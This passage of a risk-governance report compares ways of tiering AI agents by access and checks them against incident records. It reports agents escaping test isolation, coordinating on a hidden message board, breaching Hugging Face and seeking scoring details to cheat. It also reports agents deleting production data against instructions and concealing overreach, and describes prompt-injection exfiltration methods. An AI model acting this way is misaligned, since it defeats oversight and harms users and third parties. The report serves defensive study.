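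The false entry also seems to have affected the models' behavior. They had read that there was no internet, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong.

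### Access that agents gained: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest gap between the access models were granted and the access they reached became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to cybersecurity tests that the company ran without its usual production safeguards. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

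OpenAI meant each agent to work in an isolated environment. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which fetched packages from outside so that the agents didn't have to go online themselves. Many agents used the same credential for this service. The agents reached far more than the few things they had been granted access to.

| | Granted | Reached | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
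| Other agents | No contact between separate runs | Messages left in the package service | From May 12 |
| Internet | None, or limited access through a controlled service | The public internet | By May 26, and again from July 8 |
| Package service | Installing software | Administrator control | June 26 |
| Third parties | None | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems | July 11–13 |

The messages began during training, when an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already allowed agents to leave files in the service, so they could do this without exploiting a software flaw. Getting onto the internet and taking control of the service required exploiting flaws, some of which the service's developer didn't know about.

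OpenAI had a chance to intervene on June 27, the day after agents gained administrator control, when a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

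Agents kept using the service heavily until it failed on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new work, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had a new message board.

Withdrawing the credential hadn't been enough, because agents could leave messages with only the minimal permission needed to install packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were looking for information about how the test was scored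 so they could cheat.

The agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, then exploited flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own tests until July 20.

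Of the events in this history, the June 27 decision is the one an ordinary company could most easily repeat. Staff had evidence that agents were in contact with one another and had found a new route through the network, so two entries in the list of grants were plainly out of date. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not at the time know about the message board or appreciate its significance. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

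### Why a list of grants is a lower bound

A careful check of settings could have found the excess access in Amazon's and Anthropic's cases, but only part of it in OpenAI's. A reviewer might have noticed that agents allowed to leave files in a shared service could use it to communicate. But nobody could have listed flaws that were still unknown, and a weaker model with the same permissions would probably not have found them either.

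The incident supports Sharkey and colleagues' expectation that very capable systems could widen their own access. If the grants work as intended, the list is therefore a lower bound on what an agent can reach, and switching to a more capable model can widen the gap between the list and the agent's actual reach. The retailer could upgrade the model in deployment B without changing any entry in its inventory, and the new agent could still reach more systems.

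Besides capability, a model's instructions, surrounding software and tasks can affect its behavior. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents seem much more likely to look for a way around their limits when they have an impossible task.

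The retailer's agents would normally have those product safeguards, so deployment B is unlikely to repeat the Hugging Face attack. Even so, B's inventory needs correcting. Its package service presumably connects to the internet to fetch software, and every coding agent uses the same key. The entries for network routes and other agents should say that B has no direct access to either but might gain it through the package service.

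### Testing the list

The easiest tests compare the inventory with the actual settings. The retailer can look up what the service allows each credential to do, instead of trusting the set-up documents. It can also search the repository and the test machine for stray keys, which would turn up the production key in B. Then, from inside the deployment, it should try to reach addresses that ought to be closed. Anthropic asks its outside testers to verify this isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation.

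Indirect routes take more work to list. OpenAI found that cutting off agents' direct internet access was not enough when they could reach shared services connected to other systems. The retailer should trace each listed service's connections until it reaches a boundary that the agent's credentials can't change.

It can also use the model to look for gaps. Anthropic recommends having the model under test examine the configuration for weaknesses, then telling it to try to escape. People should supervise closely, and the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. The environment should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second isolated environment. For B, the test should run on a copy from which the retailer has removed every real key.

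A successful escape adds an entry to the inventory, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the boundary holds, because another attempt might succeed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason. METR concluded that agents working together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so testing a single agent could miss what a group can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that current tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use.

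Rare failures are also hard to catch. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no escape, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a coding agent that handled 200 jobs a day would escape more than once every two days on average. Anthropic's incidents were rarer, with six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If they were spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

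Tests also go out of date. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear through human error, or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is building automated tests that its own models will run regularly, and adding tripwires to catch what the tests miss. The retailer could add a tripwire by leaving a fake production key in B's repository and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. Whoever receives the alert needs the authority to stop the agent immediately.

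## Turning the list of access into a tier

To turn an inventory of access into a tier, someone has to decide whether a shell on a test machine matters more than a staff mailbox, and whether several modest permissions amount to a serious one. Published methods differ in how they weigh permissions and in the kind of result they give. Some produce a tier, one produces a list of risks to fix, and Apollo's produces a narrower design with no score.

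### Twelve scores and a maximum

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives the most explicit arithmetic. A reviewer scores an agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. Several scores could come straight from the inventory, such as those for data sensitivity and whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Others require the reviewer to judge scale, such as "blast radius", which runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. The reviewer also picks one of five autonomy levels.

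An agent is in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or if it has the highest autonomy level. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 1 if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5, though an intermediate autonomy level can raise a borderline case to Tier 2. Tier 1 calls for little more than documentation, logs and basic oversight, while Tier 3 calls for third-party validation and possibly board approval.

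Liu and colleagues keep the average to separate low risk from medium risk, but it never changes the result. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The tier is therefore always the highest score.

Using the maximum score to set the tier pushes agents into higher tiers. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents, and none is placed in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a developer types lands in Tier 2, because it keeps a memory of the current session and has access to confidential source code. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect that kind of tool to be in Tier 1.

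Using the maximum also means that a single score, which reviewers may dispute, can determine the tier. Commerce agents execute purchases and payments, but the paper's example of one scores 1 for "action authority", which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. "Full transaction execution authority" should score 3, and correcting that entry would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

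### A list of risks instead of a tier

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* describes a quite different framework from Singapore's GovTech, also called ARC (for Agentic Risk and Capability). A development team first declares which of thirteen kinds of ability its system has, such as running code, making business transactions or delegating to other agents. A register lists the known risks of each ability, along with risks from the system's components and design. The team rates the impact and likelihood of every risk from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and the team must apply controls to any risk that meets both minimums.

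In one worked example, a research assistant that searches the web starts with 38 applicable risks. Its company sets minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and 17 associated controls. A coding agent starts with 48 risks and ends with 25, but this is partly because its company sets a lower minimum for likelihood, at 3, so the final counts can't be used to rank the two agents.

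The ratings reflect consequences. For the coding agent, deleting a database rates only 3 for impact, because the agent works in a staging environment that no customer uses. The likelihood is rated 4 because this has happened at Replit. The same ability in deployment C would presumably rate 5 for impact. A list that recorded only "can edit databases" would not distinguish the two deployments.

But requiring both minimums would make either company exclude a risk rated 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and losing the live database together with its backup might well be such a risk. The retailer could fix this by keeping every risk with the top impact rating, however unlikely it seems. GovTech also leaves risks that arise from combining two abilities until the end, as part of the residual risk that remains after controls. It would be better to identify them earlier, since removing either ability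 might be the easiest control.

### Ladders of autonomy

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, starts from a distinction between agency, the range of actions a system may take, and autonomy, how freely it acts without a person. AWS sorts systems into four scopes and uses a calendar assistant to explain them.

- In Scope 1, the assistant finds free times and a person books the meeting.
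- In Scope 2, it proposes a time and asks before it sends the invitation.
- In Scope 3, it books the meeting on its own once someone asks for one.
- In Scope 4, it learns from the notes of another meeting that people agreed to meet, and books a time without anyone asking.

The AWS matrix is really a single scale, because agency and autonomy rise together. Both are absent in Scope 1, limited in Scope 2, high in Scope 3 and full in Scope 4. AWS acknowledges that an agent may have high agency and low autonomy, but no scope has that combination. An agent that could change every system in a company, but had to ask before each change, would go into Scope 2, where agency is supposedly limited. In a later post, AWS describes the matrix as a way to adjust controls to a system's autonomy level, which is a fair description.

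Suppose a developer starts each of deployment B's jobs and then leaves it to run, while C responds to alerts by itself. A would be in Scope 1, B in Scope 3 and C in Scope 4. That order is sensible, but B would stay in Scope 3 if someone replaced its practice shop with the real one. The scopes help a team choose controls such as approval steps or continuous monitoring, but they don't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

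*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* avoids this confusion by grading autonomy alone, according to the user's role. An operator directs all the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only watch or press an emergency stop. The essay says that an agent with only an observer may be justified in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

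Liu and colleagues use these five levels for their autonomy rating but do not include that allowance. Their rule would put even the unsupervised agent with only a calculator in Tier 3.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, use a ladder more cautiously. Their five levels run from an assistant that only presents information to an agent that coordinates broad tasks under supervision. They say that a level isn't a measure of risk and that a risk score shouldn't set it mechanically. The level only summarises a decision, and the detailed record of permitted actions, accounts and limits takes precedence over it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves decisions. Still, deciding the detailed permissions before assigning a level seems right to me, and schemes that start from a label would do well to copy it.

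 A team should settle the permissions first and choose the label afterwards.

### Does access have agreed critical levels?

Stix and colleagues decide on access in three steps, without calculating a score. First, they classify the deployment context as high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would refuse a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Next, they ask whether the task needs each affordance and what else the affordance would make possible. Finally, they cut permissions to the minimum the task requires.

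Stix and colleagues start with access because they find three gaps in what researchers know about capabilities and loss of control. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter. The EU's Code of Practice and the *International AI Safety Report* both list deception and self-replication, but only the report includes persuasion and offensive hacking. Researchers also don't agree on the components of a capability, such as whether an AI system that survives on its own would have to be able to copy itself. Finally, they don't agree on the level at which a capability becomes critical. When Stix and colleagues wrote, Anthropic defined a threshold for AI research by whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and Google DeepMind defined one by how much AI had sped up progress.

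Classifying by access has much the same gaps. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions, GovTech lists thirteen abilities, and Meta, as described below, asks about three properties. Shell access could count as one affordance or as hundreds. Critical levels also differ. Meta's rule allows a coding agent to change production systems without routine approval as long as it reads only trusted material, whereas Liu and colleagues would put any coding agent with production access in Tier 3.

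Deployers still have a good reason to reduce access first, though it doesn't support any particular boundary between tiers. They can usually tell which of two levels of access is safer, even without knowing where the danger begins. The retailer can take away an agent's right to delete records without deciding how much deletion is too much, and it can check that the right is gone. It has no comparable way to remove a capability from a licensed model.

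Stix and colleagues are also writing about much larger harms than the retailer's, namely loss of control on a national scale or worse, and they explicitly exclude events like the Replit deletion as too small. Their steps work for a retailer, but their claim about missing thresholds doesn't show that capability is uninformative about ordinary accidents.

### Permissions that are worse together

Some permissions are far more dangerous in combination. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes the best-known case, an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attack needs all three because each supplies one step of the theft.

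Averaging works badly here because it adds the properties together, when the attack needs all three. If each property scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, an agent with two of them has a sum of 2, which looks fairly bad, but a product of 0, because the attack lacks a step. Adding the third property raises the sum by only half, from 2 to 3, but takes the product from 0 to 1.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until research allows prompt injection to be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session": processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously and should at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

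Meta's rule is broader than the summary often given of it, which is private data, untrusted input and outward action. It also covers sensitive systems that hold no private data, and any change of state, even if nothing leaves the company. This matters for deployment B, which reads outside packages, holds confidential source code and edits the repository. Deployment B has only two parts of Willison's trifecta, because it has no obvious way to send anything out, but it has all three of Meta's properties if the retailer considers its source code private.

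The rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, according to Meta. A coding agent that reads only trusted material could satisfy the rule and still delete a production environment, as Kiro reportedly did.

Two properties can also be enough for an attack. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, an instruction hidden in a package could lead B to write a security flaw into the shop's code. Willison concedes that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The exception is still worth making for a retailer that cares more about avoiding harm than about having a memorable rule.

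Meta's rule has an expiry condition, and Anthropic has some evidence that the condition is closer to being met. In an evaluation it commissioned in 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks commands without asking the user each time. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He suggests an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to download files before running the tests. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weak evidence about attacks of a different kind. Because B installs packages all day, the retailer should keep the rule for now.

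### Scoring the three deployments

The table below applies Liu and colleagues' rubric to the retailer's deployments. B appears twice, once with the access in its inventory and once with the stray production key added. The scores assume that operations staff can interrupt C but don't approve its actions.

| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | A | B as listed | B with key | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
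| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | Whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes transactions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Outside systems | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user | Enterprise or public | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
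| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Runs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or vital data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | No accumulation | Builds up across sessions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | External paths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
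| **Sum** | | | **14** | **19** | **22** | **33** |

Suppose the retailer turns the sum into a tier by dividing it by 12 and rounding to the nearest whole number. Sums below 18 then give Tier 1, and sums of 30 or more give Tier 3.

| Rule | A | B as listed | B with key | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14 ÷ 12 = 1.17, Tier 1 | 19 ÷ 12 = 1.58, Tier 2 | 22 ÷ 12 = 1.83, Tier 2 | 33 ÷ 12 = 2.75, Tier 3 |
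| Maximum | 2, Tier 2 | 2, Tier 2 | 3, Tier 3 | 3, Tier 3 |
| Meta's three properties | At most two | Two, or three if source code is private | Three | Three |

The average puts A, B and C in three separate tiers, but adding the production key, which gives access to every real customer record, raises B's sum by only three points and leaves its tier unchanged. The maximum accounts for the key, but it puts A and B, as listed, in the same tier. A gets its 2s only because it remembers the current conversation and staff may type confidential things into it.

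An average can hide a severe risk even more than it does in this case. For example, a small agent might delete old backups after a member of staff starts it and confirms the deletion. It scores 2 for action authority, and 3 for both blast radius and reversibility because it could erase the only copy of the shop's records. The other nine scores are 1. The average is 1.42, which puts the agent in Tier 1 with the chat assistant, while using the maximum score would put it in Tier 3.

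Setting the tier by the highest score misses danger that comes from combining two permissions. Suppose the retailer's buying agent can read confidential price agreements, which scores 2 for data sensitivity, and can write to suppliers through approved portals, which scores 2 for data egress. Its highest score is 2 whether it has one of these permissions or both, but having both lets it tell one supplier what a rival charges. Adding the second permission raises the sum of its scores by one point, the same as giving it a memory of its current session. Meta's rule wouldn't flag the combination either, unless the agent also read untrusted material such as suppliers' messages.

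The twelve dimensions also leave out whether an agent reads untrusted text. Liu and colleagues list prompt injection only as an extra factor for coding assistants, and extra factors in their framework affect the recommended controls but not the tier.

The retailer can get most of the benefit of each method by applying them in order. A deployment goes in Tier 3 if it has any score of 3, all three of Meta's properties without a reliable check, or any pair that the retailer has named in advance, such as confidential prices and messages to suppliers. The average then separates the remaining deployments into Tier 1 and Tier 2, roughly as Liu and colleagues intended. A is in Tier 1 and C is in Tier 3. As listed, B is in Tier 2 if developers' review of its code counts as a reliable check, but it belongs in Tier 3 until someone removes the key.

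### Common scoring errors

One error is to set the tier by the number of tools instead of by the consequences of using them. GovTech points out that a single connector to GitHub, a service that hosts code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code, while several search tools do roughly the same thing. An agent with five search tools therefore isn't five times as dangerous as an agent with one.

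A tool's label can mislead as well. Willison describes an attack by Ayush Paul on a Claude tool that only fetched web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out facts about its user by following them. He could then read the user's name, home city and employer in the site's log of visits. A reviewer who scored the tool as read-only would have given it 1 for data egress, even though Claude could use it to send out any information it could spell. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

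Blocking one tool may also achieve little if another can reach the same data. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, the file reader in Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked access to a file of passwords and keys, so the model read the file with a shell command instead.

Reviewers also tend to assume that human approval will reliably stop dangerous actions. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic calculated that its auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and approving commands in a coding session differs from approving a large payment. But a check that fails about six times in seven can't justify a low tier by itself.

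*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that an agent that can do harm as soon as its user clicks to approve may be nearly as risky as one that never asks. The retailer should therefore score blast radius and reversibility as though the approver will say yes. This is also a reason to doubt B's place in Tier 2, which depends on developers reading its code carefully.

Better design can make approval more reliable. In Cuneo and colleagues' example of a banking assistant, a client approves a specific payee, amount and date, and the payment service rejects the transaction if any of these details change afterwards. This prevents an agent from altering an approved payment, but the client could still approve a bad one.

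The last common error is to score agents separately when they can pass work to each other. Suppose C starts three helpers. One reads customers' emails, another looks up customer records, and a third sends replies. Each has only one of Meta's properties, so each meets the rule. But if the first can pass text to the second and the second can pass records to the third, an instruction in an email can still make the third send the records out.

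Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member. That is useful when one member is dangerous by itself, but not when the danger comes from a combination, because the highest score across all agents and dimensions is the same whether a reviewer scores the agents separately or pools their access first. Pooling changes the result only under a rule about combinations of access, such as Meta's, so the retailer should apply that rule to everything that C and its helpers can reach together. Cuneo and colleagues similarly warn that combined permissions may need to be assessed across several deployments.

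Delegation can distort the autonomy score too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows the user to be another AI agent. A helper that asks C for approval at every step would therefore have a low autonomy level, even though no person had approved anything.

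## Checking the tiers against incident records

A tier is supposed to predict harm, so the deployments that the retailer puts in Tier 3 should go wrong more often, or more seriously, than those in Tier 1. Several groups published large collections of public AI incident records in 2026. These are good evidence of how agents fail, but they don't help much in judging which kind of tier predicts failure, mainly because people don't report deployments where nothing went wrong.

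### What a fair test needs

To compare the two kinds of tier across a large set of deployments, a researcher would need to know which model each one used, what it could access, whether it caused harm, and how many comparable deployments ran without an incident.

The last of these is the denominator, and leaving it out can reverse the result. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents involving agents with production credentials and 10 involving agents without them. If 6,000 agents had such credentials and 500 did not, the incident rates would be 0.5% and 2%, so the agents with credentials would have a lower rate despite having three times as many incidents.

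Model capability and access also have to vary independently. If companies give production credentials only to agents that run on their best models, a researcher can't tell from incident counts whether the model or the credentials affected the number of incidents. The researcher would need records from some weak models with broad access and some strong ones with very little.

Finally, the test has to separate realised harm from harm that researchers showed to be possible, because people often call both "incidents". The Replit deletion in July 2025 was realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, but nobody documented a customer who lost any.

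### The autonomy gradient

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of event in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 records disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, merged duplicates, and included an event only if they could quote a source that established it. In their main group of 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

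The share rises with autonomy, from 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval to 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues judged autonomy by what the system did during the incident, regardless of what its maker advertised. For example, Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval during a task its user had set.

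The percentages are shares of published records and don't account for the number of deployments. The mix of sources also changes from one level of autonomy to the next. Field records describe real attacks and accidents, and they usually involve harm because harm is often what brought the event to public notice. Research records describe flaws that somebody reported to a vendor or demonstrated in a test, and they almost never involve harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that full autonomy makes an agent more than six times as dangerous.

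The mix of field and research records can create a gradient by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at every level of autonomy, 90% of field records involve harm and no research records do. If security researchers mostly study assistants, a collection might look like this.

| | Field records | Research records | Records with harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
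| Autonomous agents | 60 | 40 | 54 | 54% |

The autonomous agents look six times worse, although autonomy makes no difference in the example. Grouping the registry's real counts the same way gives a similar pattern.

| Autonomy | Field records with harm | Research records with harm | Field records as a share of all | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% | 8% |
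| Needs approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 56% | 54% |

At every level, the share of records with harm is close to the share that came from the field. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each level the same mix of sources, the shares with harm at the four levels became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which show almost no gradient.

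This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, they will also have more field records, and reweighting will remove the real effect along with the false one, so Kumar and colleagues don't treat the reweighted figures as a causal estimate. Two of the figures they reweighted for agents that need approval also rest on only one or two records each.

A few publishers that supply many records can also shift the overall results. One independent research site supplied 75 of the main group's records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

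The more serious gap for the retailer is that autonomy is only part of access, and the registry has little data on the rest. The field for each agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. There was also too little information to analyse agents' authority or whether anyone could reverse their actions. For 390 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Nobody could use this registry to check whether a high score for data sensitivity or reversibility predicts harm.

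Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The alarming interpretation of the gradient would help sell those products, so their rejection of it is somewhat more credible.

### Twelve failures at both levels of autonomy

In the Carnegie Mellon University study *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how failures change as agents do more on their own. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, for incidents involving agents. They then read the linked news reports and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it. Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots and voice assistants.

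Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then sorted all the incidents by type of failure and by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed.

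| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| User can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
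| The error is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly remedy the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behavior drifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| User becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 | 5 |

One incident can appear in several rows. All twelve failures occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. The problem at low autonomy was usually an output that somebody might still check or correct, whereas at high autonomy the agent had often already acted. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails while its user, an alignment director at Meta, told it to stop from a phone. Another agent, while exploring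 a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

The counts don't estimate how common each failure is in use, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their size. Two of them are still suggestive. Of the 60 incidents where people saw the error too late to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy, as one would expect if agents finish a job before anyone looks. Agents exceeded what the user had delegated in about 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. Closer involvement may help people catch an agent that oversteps, but not make it overstep less often. If so, the retailer is right to score reversibility separately from autonomy.

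Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the form of a failure depended less on the model's competence than on how the deployment was configured. Their examples make this plausible, but they didn't test it, because they sorted incidents by autonomy and not by the model's ability. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so they tend to involve newer models as well as more freedom. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they found no new failures at high autonomy partly because they built the list from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

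The study gives a rare indication of how much a search can miss. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the two databases hold about 230 more, so the search found roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents. This estimate covers only events that reached a database.

General databases also contain relatively few autonomous agents. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two AI models classify 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that about 10% involved systems acting over several steps with little supervision, many of them vehicles or robots. Autonomy was among the categories the two models agreed on least. Wang and colleagues' human coders agreed on it almost perfectly, but they had only two broad levels to choose from. Perez adds that an event is less likely to reach the database when somebody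 quietly stops the system before it does harm. Incident records will therefore tend to miss the approvals and restrictions that worked.

### Records that come from developers

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence (*Progress Report*, 2026). Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

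Where METR found the cases largely determines what they can show.

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Almost half of the cases in METR's collection come from Anthropic's publications, which reflects how much Anthropic discloses and is no reason to think its models behave worse than others. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It gathered the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies took part voluntarily and could redact information or withdraw without anyone being told. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

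Even if METR's collection were complete, it couldn't settle whether capability tiers or access tiers predict incidents better. Its cases come mostly from leading developers' strongest models of early 2026, so there are few weaker models for comparison. METR also selected cases for what the agent did, whether or not anyone suffered harm. The clearest pattern it found is that agents routinely overreached or deceived when their tasks were hard, and neither kind of tier usually records task difficulty.

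Developers have logs of the runs where nothing went wrong, which public databases lack. The 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July provided a denominator for an incident rate, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

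Dividing the seven runs now known by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give a reassuringly low but almost meaningless rate, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A useful denominator would include only runs in which a model had a hacking task and could reach the internet.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents. A database entry written in July would have listed the configuration as the cause and omitted the models' contribution.

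### Did incidents follow permissions?

Cyera, which sells data security, makes the boldest claim in favour of access. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, they say, an AI system did the damage with no attacker involved. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. In their view, the incidents "followed the new permissions rather than any new model release".

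Their lead example is PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, its coding agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent used a token for the hosting service Railway that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete production data. The agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

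This is very close to deployment B with the stray key. A list of granted access would have made the agent look fairly safe, but a reviewer who looked up what the token allowed would have put it in the top tier. The model's tier would not have helped, because it was the same for every company using that model. According to Halamish and Tokarev, the agent had also overridden explicit safety instructions, so its propensities mattered too. Nobody knows how many other agents held equally broad tokens that month and deleted nothing.

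The PocketOS incident therefore shows that access can determine how bad an accident is. Cyera's claim about the trend needs much more evidence, and the counts behind it are carelessly reported. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Their chart of the 137 cases of real-world damage also doesn't match their text.

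| Type of damage | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 69 | 65 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
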